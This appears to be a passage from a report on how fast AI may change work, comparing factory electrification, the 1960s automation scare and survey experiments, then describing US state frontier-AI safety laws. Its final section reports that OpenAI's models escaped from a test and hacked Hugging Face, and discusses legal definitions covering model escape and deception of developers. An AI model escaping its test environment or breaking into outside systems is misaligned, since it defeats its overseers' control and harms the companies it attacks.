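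Changes in the labour market also contributed to the acceleration. Mass immigration from Europe stopped in 1914, and after 1920 the real hourly wages of industrial workers were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a new reason to save labour and keep good workers. David estimated that the growth of motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration.

Records from individual factories also link electricity to the gains. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, studied North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 and found that those who electrified raised their productivity and output compared with those who did not. Average wages rose, though the effects on workers were mixed. According to Devine, national factory output rose by 64% during the 1920s while hours worked fell by 5%.

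The effect on the whole economy was smaller. US output grew by about a third between 1920 and 1930, or 2.9% a year, although the Depression had begun by 1930. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 3.3–3.5% a year if AI progress is rapid. Economists who forecast from historical trends can therefore allow for a technology with as large an effect as electricity, but they leave little room for one with a much larger effect.

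### What the engineers expected

In the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines. By 1904 most observers expected it to take over for nearly all large tools, and the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. Dunn was right, but the change took longer than he expected. Unit drive did not become the most common method until after the First World War, and as late as 1926 an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses.

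The people selling the technology misjudged the source of the gains. One engineer at an electrical company recalled promising customers savings of 20–60% on coal. The customers found that other savings, which nobody had promised them, were worth more.

In 1915, a sceptic could reasonably have concluded that the salesmen had exaggerated, since thirty years of electric motors had produced no visible surge in productivity. That view would have seemed right for even longer than Dunn's seemed wrong. Within ten years, the surge had come. This year's productivity statistics can therefore mislead anyone judging AI, but the episode doesn't show that a surge must always come, because a technology that never raised productivity would have looked the same in its first thirty years.

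### Forty-five years on average

Economists have measured how long many other technologies took to spread. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster than old ones. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) extended the work to 25 technologies and estimated a lag of 42 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper that adds digital and green technologies, estimated 41 years.

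These averages are similar to David's forty years, but they measure the *adoption lag*, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. David's forty years are the time between a technology's arrival and a large effect. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and American factories were using it to drive machines a year later, so the United States had hardly any adoption lag. The averages are long because some inventions took generations to reach countries far from where they began. Chatbots reached users in most of the world within months, so an average of 45 years is a poor guide to them.

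Comin and Mestieri measure how intensively a country uses a technology separately from when the technology arrives. Intensive use comes more slowly than arrival, and even after technologies have arrived, countries outside the West use them about half as much as Western countries do.

The lags also vary widely around the average. Comin and Mestieri report that lags near the top of the range are ten times as long as those near the bottom. The average of about 42 years is therefore of little use for forecasting the next technology, unless the forecaster also knows why some lags were short.

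Studies for a US government commission in the 1960s came closer to the question that matters for AI, which is how fast a technology spreads among companies in a country that already has it. The economist Edwin Mansfield followed 12 innovations in four industries and found that it took between 1 and 15 years for half of the firms to adopt them. Frank Lynn examined 20 major innovations and found that the time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years early in the century to 14 after the Second World War. Both samples were small, but they indicate that companies often adopt new methods much faster than factories adopted unit drive.

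### The automation scare

The commission was created because many Americans feared automation. Unemployment had risen gradually since the Korean War, and some people blamed the new computers and self-regulating machines. In 1962 President Kennedy called maintaining full employment in an age of automation the major domestic challenge of the decade.

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Johnson a memorandum arguing for the most pessimistic view of automation. It predicted that *cybernation*, the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, would make almost unlimited production possible with less and less human labour. The committee's other two revolutions were in weapons and human rights. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, so the dispute over automation was partly between experts.

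The memorandum drew its evidence from official statistics. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the early 1960s, and productivity was rising faster than its historical average. Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, the signatories attributed only about 200,000 to private industry's own efforts. They also thought the unemployment rate was misleading because it left out people who had given up looking. They estimated that more than eight million people wanted work, twice the official number. Because they believed machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes, they wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

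That August, Congress set up its own inquiry, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson. In its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission rejected the idea that a glut of productivity was about to make employment obsolete. It found that technological change had sped up in recent decades, but that there had been no sharp break and one was unlikely in the next ten years.

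The commission blamed unemployment on weak demand. If each worker produces 2.8% more every year and the labour force grows by 1.9%, demand must grow by about 4.7% a year to keep everyone employed. Shorter working hours reduce this to a little over 4%. The economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5% for long, so the commission did not think full employment would come by itself, but it thought governments could secure it with tax cuts and spending.

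Despite their opposite forecasts, the two groups recommended some of the same things. The commission also wanted a minimum income for families, and it wanted the government to hire people who could not find other work. Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency, while two others thought it gave technology too little credit.

The public's views are harder to establish. Howard Bowen, who chaired the commission, wrote in its introduction that the vast majority of people accepted technological change as beneficial, and that fear of technological unemployment was perhaps the main reason for the inquiry. Both statements could be true, since Americans today expect both faster growth and fewer jobs. But Bowen cited no poll for either, so they are only an official's impression of public opinion.

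### What happened to unemployment

Contrary to the pessimists' expectations, unemployment fell from 5.1% when Congress passed the law creating the commission to 4.0% when the commission finished its report eighteen months later. The rate averaged about 3.5% in 1969, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969. Productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, although the memorandum's signatories had expected it to speed up.

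The fall in unemployment does not cleanly refute the memorandum. The signatories had written that military and space spending was holding unemployment down, and the Vietnam War increased military spending. The commission credited the tax cuts of early 1964 with much of the improvement and named the war as a reason to expect more. With smaller tax cuts and no war, unemployment would probably have fallen more slowly, but that would have supported the commission's theory about demand as much as the memorandum's theory about machines.

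The committee was partly right to worry about people leaving the labour force. The share of men working or looking for work fell from 81% in 1964 to 78% in 1975. But women were taking jobs in large numbers, and the overall share rose.

The commission published a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that 88.7 million Americans would have jobs in 1975, up from 70.4 million in 1964. The actual number was about 86 million, 3% lower. The estimate assumed 3% unemployment, but the rate averaged about 8.5% in 1975, after an oil crisis and a severe recession. Employment still came close to the estimate because more people had joined the labour force than the forecasters expected. Computers were not the main cause of job losses that year, though someone who lost a job could have blamed them.

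The commission thought the general level of unemployment depended on demand, but it acknowledged that technology often displaced particular workers. Farm employment had fallen from 8.2 million to 4.8 million between 1947 and 1964, and coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs in seven years. Many of the displaced farm workers were Black Southerners who moved to cities just as factories stopped hiring people without much schooling. Unemployment among non-white workers was 9.8% in 1964, about twice the white rate. A projection for 1975 put the non-white rate at more than five times the overall rate if non-white workers kept only their existing share of each occupation.

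The memorandum had described the same victims. Its signatories were wrong to conclude that the whole country would soon be out of work too, but the people they described had lost their livelihoods. A miner in Appalachia could not have learned much about his prospects from national unemployment figures.

### The telephone operators

A more recent study follows both the workers a machine displaced and those who would have taken the same jobs later. In the early 1900s, telephone operators connected each call by hand, and the job was one of the most common for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the national network, and most operator jobs in the cities that converted disappeared.

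Because cities switched at different times, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares young women's employment in cities that had switched with cities that had not yet switched. This separates the effect of the machines from that of national events such as the Depression. Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as those who reached it before. Some took clerical jobs, and others took lower-skilled service work, including kinds that had not existed earlier.

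The operators themselves did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced women from one census to the next and found that, ten years later, former operators were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paid occupations or not working. In *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a summary of their research, they note that people at the time feared instead that openings for the young had gone for good.

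Perhaps the difference arises because a school-leaver can train for whatever work is available, while a woman of thirty with ten years at a switchboard has a skill that nobody will pay for. If so, job losses that looked catastrophic to an operator who considered only her colleagues would not have worried an economist who considered only the employment rate.

Someone who tells Pew that AI will lead to fewer jobs may be thinking of the occupations it automates, as happened to switchboard operators, while an economist who expects little change in total employment may also be counting jobs elsewhere, such as in offices. Both could be right about AI, as both would have been about telephone automation.

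The operators' experience is an imperfect guide to the effects of AI for two reasons. In the payroll data on AI so far, early-career workers have lost ground while experienced ones have not, the reverse of what happened in the 1930s. Also, some of the young women who could no longer become operators found work as typists and clerks, but AI is good at clerical work, so those jobs may disappear too.

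### Slow diffusion as the default

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply this kind of history to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI should be thought of as a powerful general tool like electricity or the internet, and that its effects will probably take decades to unfold. They do not use "normal" to mean minor, since they regard electrification as normal too.

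Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on distinguishing three things that headlines tend to merge: better AI methods, useful products built with them, and the spread of those products through the economy. Laboratories can improve methods in months, but a product for hospitals also has to be reliable, which takes longer, and then doctors, insurers and regulators have to change how they work. The slowest of these steps determines how quickly the change happens. Narayanan and Kapoor expect particular caution where mistakes are dangerous.

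Factory electrification fits this account closely. Motors were good enough for unit drive by about 1904, but adoption then had to wait for new buildings, machine tools, power companies and people who knew how to use them. AI's record in 2026 also fits parts of the account. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but Hartley and colleagues found that the share of American workers who use generative AI at work had levelled off during 2025.

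The view also helps explain why the public expects little change. Most people notice a technology when it changes their workplace, so a person who expects little change in her own job over five years may be forecasting diffusion well without knowing anything about AI. The view has less bearing on the experts' forecasts of capability, which Narayanan and Kapoor could accept in full.

### Reasons AI could spread faster

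AI is easier to install than electric power was, but it may not spread as broadly. A factory owner had to wait until the old plant wore out, while a company whose staff already have computers can give all of them an AI model in a day. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compared electricity and information technology in *General Purpose Technologies* and found that American users adopted electricity more broadly, although information technology seemed more revolutionary. David also warned that the comparison with electricity might be too optimistic about computers. Belts and shafts wear out and force an owner to choose a replacement, but a company's procedures and records can last indefinitely.

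Unlike electric motors, AI may also help produce its own successors. By August 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted. This makes rapid progress in methods more likely, and Narayanan and Kapoor's critics think it invalidates comparisons with every earlier technology. But the history of electric factories suggests that better motors would not have sped up adoption much after 1904. Self-improvement would speed up the adoption of AI only if AI also did some of the slow work that adoption requires.

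AI might change companies faster than electricity changed factories. Electrification was delayed partly by a shortage of engineers who could redesign a plant, but an AI agent that understood a company's records could redesign its procedures without waiting for a generation of consultants to learn how. If an agent could do a whole job from beginning to end, a company would have less to redesign. New firms could also avoid the problem. Electric power companies sold unit drive most easily to manufacturers who were building new plants, and a start-up that relies on AI from its first day has no old system to scrap. Established firms would then have to adapt or lose customers. This would happen faster in software than in hospitals, because a software competitor is easier to start.

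The best-supported reply is that AI adoption has already been quick. Pew found that 33% of US adults used chatbots in 2024 and 49% in 2026. Generative AI assisted with about 4% of American work hours by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Electric motors took sixteen years to reach a similar share of factory power.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates how much people use AI, because many people who use a chatbot use it rarely. AI's share of work hours hardly rose between 2024 and early 2026, which partly supports them, though the more capable models released since then could bring a second jump.

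Between 1899 and 1909 the electric share of factory power grew at least fivefold, or about 17% a year. If AI's share of work hours grew at that rate from 4.1% in late 2024, it would reach roughly 10% or 11% during 2030. The public respondents to LEAP forecast 10%, and the experts forecast 18%. The public's forecast therefore implies that AI will spread about as fast as electric motors did in their best early decade, and the experts' forecast implies considerably faster growth. The match with the public's forecast is partly luck, because horsepower and AI-assisted work hours are different measures. Still, a forecast that looks slow beside the claims of AI companies can be quite fast by historical standards.

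### What two cases can show

Electrification shows that a technology can raise productivity a great deal, but only after decades. The automation scare of the 1960s shows that well-informed people can see real displacement of workers and wrongly conclude that work is ending. Neither case shows how often these things happen, because writers choose them knowing how they ended. People remember the dynamo because it eventually transformed the factory, and the automation scare because the fear turned out to be exaggerated.

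The same sources also contain evidence for the opposite lessons. The commission's figures show that farming lost its workers to machines and never regained them. Some of the innovations in Mansfield's study reached half of an industry's firms within a few years. A writer who chose those two examples could conclude, from equally genuine evidence, that technology spreads quickly and destroys occupations for good.

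Both cases also come from the United States, which had unusual advantages. Manufacturers in the 1920s had cheap capital and fast-growing markets, and the government in the 1960s was willing to cut taxes to create jobs. The telephone operators Feigenbaum and Gross studied looked for new work in an economy that was creating clerical jobs in every city. A country without those conditions might have electrified more slowly or absorbed fewer displaced workers.

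These episodes are also limited evidence about the expectations gap, because engineers, campaigners and officials left a detailed record of what they expected, but ordinary workers mostly did not. The engineers of 1904 expected unit drive to arrive sooner than it did, and the signatories of 1964 expected mass unemployment that never came. Those errors don't establish that the public does well to discount excited experts, because the commission's experts were mostly right and nobody knows whether a factory hand in 1904 would have predicted the date better than Dunn.

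## What happens when people are told that change is near

Researchers can ask people whether a warning that AI-driven change is near would alter what they want from the government. If the public expects slower progress than experts do only because people have not heard the experts' forecasts, publicising those forecasts should change public expectations, and perhaps demand for retraining, regulation or a basic income.

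Several teams have tested parts of this idea with *survey experiments*. They divide respondents into groups at random, give each group a different text or task, and then ask everyone the same questions. A *control group* gets neither. Because respondents are assigned at random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the text or task.

### One forecast with three dates

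UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran on 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The texts described machines that could replace many kinds of workers, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The control group read no forecast.

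Respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated their worry about losing work. They also gave their views on a basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining. Menon and Zhang drew on *construal level theory*, a psychological account of how people's sense of time affects their judgement of risk. If nearness makes a threat feel more real, a date two years away should alarm people more than one 36 years away.

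The nearer dates did not generally make people more worried, and none of the dates changed their policy preferences. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that had read a forecast, taken together, were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group and expected automation slightly sooner. Individually, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a longer account from Menon's university, UC Merced.

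Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a date only two or six years away, but this is a guess because they did not test how much people believed the forecasts. If respondents rejected the near dates, a more trusted messenger or better evidence might still change their minds, but no messenger would make much difference if they believed the dates and wanted the same policies anyway.

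The result for 2060 may also be partly due to chance. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and comparing two of them on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. All three forecasts could have raised worry by a similar small amount, with only one passing the threshold for significance. The combined result is consistent with this. So is the distance of the date, since someone aged 45 in 2024 would be 81 in 2060 and could hardly have feared for her own job then. She may have reacted to the list of professions and ignored the year.

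The experiment found no effect on policy support, but its groups were small. It could easily have missed a rise of three or four points in support for retraining, though probably not one of ten. Support for retraining was also high to begin with, at least in the later survey by Karger and colleagues, where 78.5% of the public favoured it, so a warning had few people left to persuade. High initial support does not explain the result for basic income, which about half the public in that survey did not support.

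*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reviews earlier experiments and reports that Zhang had already found the same pattern in a series of studies published in 2022. Information about automation, whether general or specific to a person's job, changed people's beliefs about the risks but not the policies they supported. In another experiment from that year, people who read about technological risk wanted measures to slow technological change but did not want more compensation for workers.

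### A politician's argument

Menon and Zhang's respondents read a forecast with no argument about what the government should do. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) added such an argument in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some respondents read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician, and a control group of 3,304 read nothing.

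The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A third politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly to continue.

Before reading anything, about two thirds of participants already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Few participants knew much about the technology. When offered a small payment for choosing the correct description of how a chatbot works from three options, only 24% chose the right one, prediction, which is fewer than random guessing would produce.

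| Change from the control group, percentage points | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear change |

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States. The 2.7-point rise in Germany was within the margin of error. The effects were about twice as large among respondents who made few mistakes on the comprehension questions. This suggests inattentive readers diluted the main results, although careful readers may also be easier to persuade.

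Support for specific policies changed much less. Respondents could choose any number of nine policies, including a minimum wage, a universal income, a tax on firms that use robots, and the break-up of large technology companies. All three statements raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar, small amounts. Optimistic and pessimistic arguments are unlikely to have persuaded people of the same thing, so the likelier cause is that reading three paragraphs on AI made people think harder about the policies. The content did matter for the robot tax, which more people supported after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one, and for innovation tax credits, where the optimistic and balanced statements raised support by over three points.

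The arguments therefore changed answers to the yes-or-no question, but not to most of the questions about concrete measures. This helps reconcile the experiment with Menon and Zhang's, since they asked about concrete measures. It is easier to agree that politicians should do something than to change one's mind about a minimum wage, on which most adults held a view long before they heard of ChatGPT.

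### Forty-three in a hundred, then three

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether people would act. They posted three petitions on Change.org, each matching one of the statements. Almost 43% of respondents said they intended to sign one. These respondents received a link to their chosen petition at the end of the survey, and about 3% of the whole sample signed.

Part of that drop is due to inconvenience. The polling company did not allow the link to appear when respondents made their choice, so after finishing a long questionnaire they had to open another website and sign publicly. Still, the result is a useful warning about polls, because many of the 64% who want intervention will not spend two minutes asking for it. Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the American population would be 6.8 million signatures, but that assumes everyone would receive a paid survey and a link.

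The paper's title says that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilise people, but the evidence for this is narrower. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by 3 to 3.5 points, while the pessimistic statement, which most resembles an expert's warning, had no significant effect. The drop was clearest in the United States, at about five points for both statements. In Germany and Italy it was between one and three points and could be due to chance. The researchers could not link real signatures to the statements people had read, so these effects concern only stated intentions.

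People over 65 did respond to the warning. The pessimistic statement raised their willingness to sign by nearly seven points, and most of them no longer have a job to lose. Battiston and colleagues examined many subgroups, so this result could be due to chance, but it fits their finding that none of the statements changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs within five years. The extra demand for intervention came from concern about the country or other workers.

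The statements mostly weakened people's existing views. The optimistic politician's statement reduced pessimists' demand for intervention, and the pessimistic politician's statement made optimists more concerned about jobs. Readers were therefore less divided afterwards than the control group, as measured by the balance between optimistic and pessimistic petitions. Of those who signed a petition, 52% chose the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues think this explains why parties rarely campaign on AI, since they gain little from an issue where arguments move voters towards the middle and nobody yet knows who will lose out.

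When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they no longer found any difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any policy. They note that Donald Trump was elected and the German government fell in between. But those events reached all four groups, so they could have erased the differences only by overwhelming the statements' influence. A follow-up of this size would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect, but could have missed an effect half as large.

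### Reassurance from research

A forecast of sudden change did not move people much, but an earlier experiment shows that their beliefs about jobs can change. In early 2019, before generative AI was in wide use, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany who had a job or were looking for one (*The End of Work Feels Near*, 2022). More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and only about one in ten expected it to lower unemployment.

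One group read that new technology need not reduce employment, because it also creates work, and that a study of several countries had found no net job losses from industrial robots. Their concern about national unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, the typical person in this group would have been less worried than about 56% of the control group. Another group read that robots reduce the share of work done by low-skilled workers. Their answers hardly changed, since about 90% of respondents already expected unequal effects.

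The information brought public beliefs closer to the research, but it did not push policy views in one direction. Arntz and colleagues had recorded people's attitudes to technology beforehand. Pessimists accounted for most of the fall in worry about unemployment, but their policy views did not change. Optimists came to want less government intervention, while people with neutral attitudes shifted weakly towards wanting more. People can draw opposite conclusions from the news that jobs lost and jobs created roughly balance, because some may focus on total employment being safe and others on the workers who will have to find new jobs.

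Arntz and colleagues also found that the change in perceptions persisted in a follow-up survey, unlike the effects of the politicians' statements. Their respondents had read a finding from a named study about events that had already happened. Readers can accept that as fact, but they have less reason to accept a stranger's prediction for 2026, and a politician's speech gives them only one side of an argument. The comparison is loose because the experiments also differ in date, question and sample, but it suggests that a public campaign would change more minds with evidence of what AI has already done than with experts' predictions of when change will come.

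### Seeing or using the machine

People can also learn about AI by watching it work. Gallego, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *What if you see it?*, recruited about 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the United States, from 98 occupations exposed to generative AI. Some watched a video of ChatGPT doing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The video did not state whether this was good or bad news.

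On average, workers who watched it became more optimistic about the technology's impact, but a substantial share felt more threatened. Those who felt more threatened gave more support to AI regulation, taxes on automation, protection from foreign trade, and *codetermination*, a system that gives employees a say in running their company. They also warmed towards "backlash" parties, which campaign against the established political order. Workers who became more optimistic moved the other way on policy.

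The video's effect on support for redistribution is less certain. According to the 2025 summary, threatened workers wanted more redistribution. *What if you see it?* (2026), Gallego's later summary of the same experiment, reports that the effects were concentrated on new, AI-specific policies, not the traditional welfare state. Battiston and colleagues, citing a version of the study, also describe an effect on restrictions but none on classic redistribution. The finding on restrictions is safer to rely on because it appears in every account.

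These results also rest on more assumptions than a plain comparison of groups. Nobody can observe how a worker who saw the video would have felt without it, so the researchers could not directly identify the people it made more fearful. They used *principal stratification*, a statistical method for estimating a treatment's effects among people who would react to it in a particular way. If its assumptions fail, some of the apparent effect of feeling threatened could come from other differences between people who feel threatened easily and those who don't.

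In a July 2023 experiment, Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain and asked about half of them to use ChatGPT for three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments, and answering questions about a difficult text. The rest did the same tasks without it.

*Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) reports that the people who used ChatGPT were no more afraid of losing their jobs. They were more positive about AI and less keen for the government to restrict it. Yet they supported job guarantees and help with retraining more strongly, and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues call this a *sociotropic* response, meaning one based on concern for society rather than self-interest. In their interpretation, people who expected to gain from AI thought others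 might lose through no fault of their own.

The researchers had not predicted this result. In their registered plan, they expected ChatGPT to make people more afraid, and fear to make them want more protection. They added the sociotropic explanation to account for the results, so a new experiment would need to test it. Everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account, when most British adults had never used the tool. People who felt threatened by AI were presumably less likely to have signed up.

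### Beliefs and demands do not move together

| What people received | Beliefs afterwards | Policy views afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for 2026, 2030 or 2060 (US, 2024) | Slightly more worry about job loss | No change found |
| A pessimistic politician's statement (three countries, 2024) | No change in the perceived risk to one's own job | More demand for intervention, gone two months later |
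| Research showing no net job losses (US and Germany, 2019) | Less worry about unemployment | Optimists wanted less intervention, pessimists the same as before |
| A video of ChatGPT doing one's main task (three countries) | More optimism on average, more fear among some | Fearful workers wanted restrictions, optimistic ones wanted fewer |
| Using ChatGPT for office tasks (Britain, 2023) | More positive about AI | Less support for restrictions, more for job guarantees and retraining |

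None of the experiments fully supports the usual argument for informing the public, which assumes that people who learn AI will change work soon will fear for their jobs and therefore ask the government for help. Menon and Zhang's respondents worried a little more but asked for nothing new. British ChatGPT users asked for more help but were no more afraid of losing their jobs. In the German–US study, the people whose worry about unemployment fell most did not change their policy views.

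The evidence fits better with the idea that what people want from the government depends on whom they expect AI to hurt. Workers who feel threatened by a machine that does their own task want to slow it down or tax it. People who feel safe but expect others to suffer are more willing to pay for job guarantees and retraining. Closing the expectations gap would then increase support for both kinds of policy, but among different people. The ChatGPT users who wanted more social protection also wanted fewer restrictions on AI. This interpretation draws on five experiments with different questions, so it is weaker than a result from any one of them.

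People also respond differently to information about the country than to information about their own work. Politicians' statements about the economy did not change respondents' views of their own jobs, while the video made some workers hopeful and others fearful. An information campaign can easily distribute national forecasts, but showing every worker what AI can do with their own tasks would be hard.

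Changing people's beliefs can also have little further effect, even on matters more personal than government policy. Between November 2023 and January 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and told some of them how experts rated ChatGPT on their job tasks. This changed those workers' beliefs but little else.

### Whether the results still hold

All the dated experiments took place before the AI advances of 2026, and the date in the forecast of transformative AI by 2026 has now arrived. People who doubted the forecast in March 2024 can point out that AI has not replaced software engineers, teachers and nurses on a mass scale, while those who believed it can point to the mathematics AI has produced and the length of the software tasks it can finish. If researchers repeated the experiment now with a date of 2028, recent progress might make the new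 date more believable, but the missed 2026 date might make people more sceptical.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's public respondents still expected slow progress, even though they had seen two more years of real news about AI since Menon and Zhang's experiment. This fits the claim that beliefs about timing are hard to change, though the forecasts predate that autumn's mathematical breakthroughs.

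People's experience of AI has changed more than their expectations of it. In Britain in 2023, one session with ChatGPT made people more positive about AI on average. If that effect were reliable, the spread of chatbots since then should have improved public opinion, but Pew's surveys of Americans show no such improvement. The British study had warned that perceived risk might grow as companies used AI more widely and the winners and losers became clearer. An hour spent improving an email with ChatGPT does not expose people to losses such as a rejected job application.

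The political findings are probably the most out of date. Battiston and colleagues based their claim that parties avoid AI on Facebook posts collected up to November 2025 and on programmes for elections between 2022 and 2025. They found that a person's political ideology made no significant difference to how the statements affected them, but in YouGov's 2026 poll, Democrats were far more alarmed than Republicans about the risks of AI. The study's politicians were also fictitious, so respondents were not reacting to leaders they knew. A statement from a real party leader might now divide supporters and opponents instead of bringing their views closer.

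Newer experiments could settle some of this. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* is a registered plan for a survey of 1,500 people that varies several things independently. Respondents see videos that present AI as either a substitute for workers or a complement to them. Separately, half of them read the phrase "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions. Comparing the two halves would show how much a reminder of AI alone changes answers. Such a reminder is the most likely reason that all of the politicians' statements slightly raised support for the same policies.

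*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a more personal way to make a distant risk feel near. In its first experiment, on cuts to American science funding, participants use an AI tool to write about a future in which they must wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government has cut the grants that train specialists. One comparison group reads about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, and another uses the same tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. These comparisons let the researchers separate the effect of imagining the loss from the effects of reading a moving story or using the tool. They predicted that the exercise would make the cuts feel closer and so raise support for funding.

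A version of the study about AI could ask some legal clerks to write about the month after their firm stops hiring clerks, and compare their answers with those of clerks who have read only a date for that change. It would also need to ask both groups how likely they think that future is, since Menon and Zhang could not distinguish disbelief from indifference with their design.

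## Laws passed ahead of the change, and the public support behind them

Telling people that AI will soon change their work has had little effect on what they want from government. Yet three US states have passed laws to prevent AI disasters that have not happened, and members of Congress have proposed going much further. Some of these measures depend on forecasts much more than others. One way to compare them is by the burden each would impose if the future it guards against never came.

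### Three state laws about catastrophe

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers *frontier models*, defined as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive's unofficial copy of the law, shows that the heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger.

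The law defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. To count, the incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. LEAP's typical public respondent thought a similar disaster much less likely than the experts did, but still gave it about a one in three chance by 2050. That is high enough to give someone who holds the public's view good reason to want companies to report dangerous incidents.

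The legislators gave no date or probability. They wrote only that "there is concern" that advanced systems could pose such risks, and that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. If no catastrophe ever comes, the law's main burden will have been some paperwork.

The law put a light burden on companies partly because its supporters had given up the more demanding provisions. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and then asked a working group of experts for recommendations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, SB 53 put those recommendations into effect with a "very light-touch approach". An earlier version passed the state Senate 37–0. To meet opponents' objections, legislators then removed independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum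 penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic supported the bill, while several business groups opposed it or wanted further changes.

In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office promised "commonsense guardrails", more public trust and continued innovation, rather than presenting the law as a defence against disaster. A voter who expected little from AI could support all of those aims.

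New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it shares some key definitions with California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It provides for more supervision than California's law. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will register developers, charge them fees, issue regulations and publish annual reports on AI safety risks. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

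Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. California's legislators dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030.

### A hack the law did not cover

In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the incident and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, thinks this was a mistake.

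The law did not apply, probably because of how it defines a reportable incident. An incident is reportable if it causes death or injury through stolen model weights or loss of control, or if it causes harm on the catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer can also be reportable, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in at another company that injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars is unlikely to qualify.

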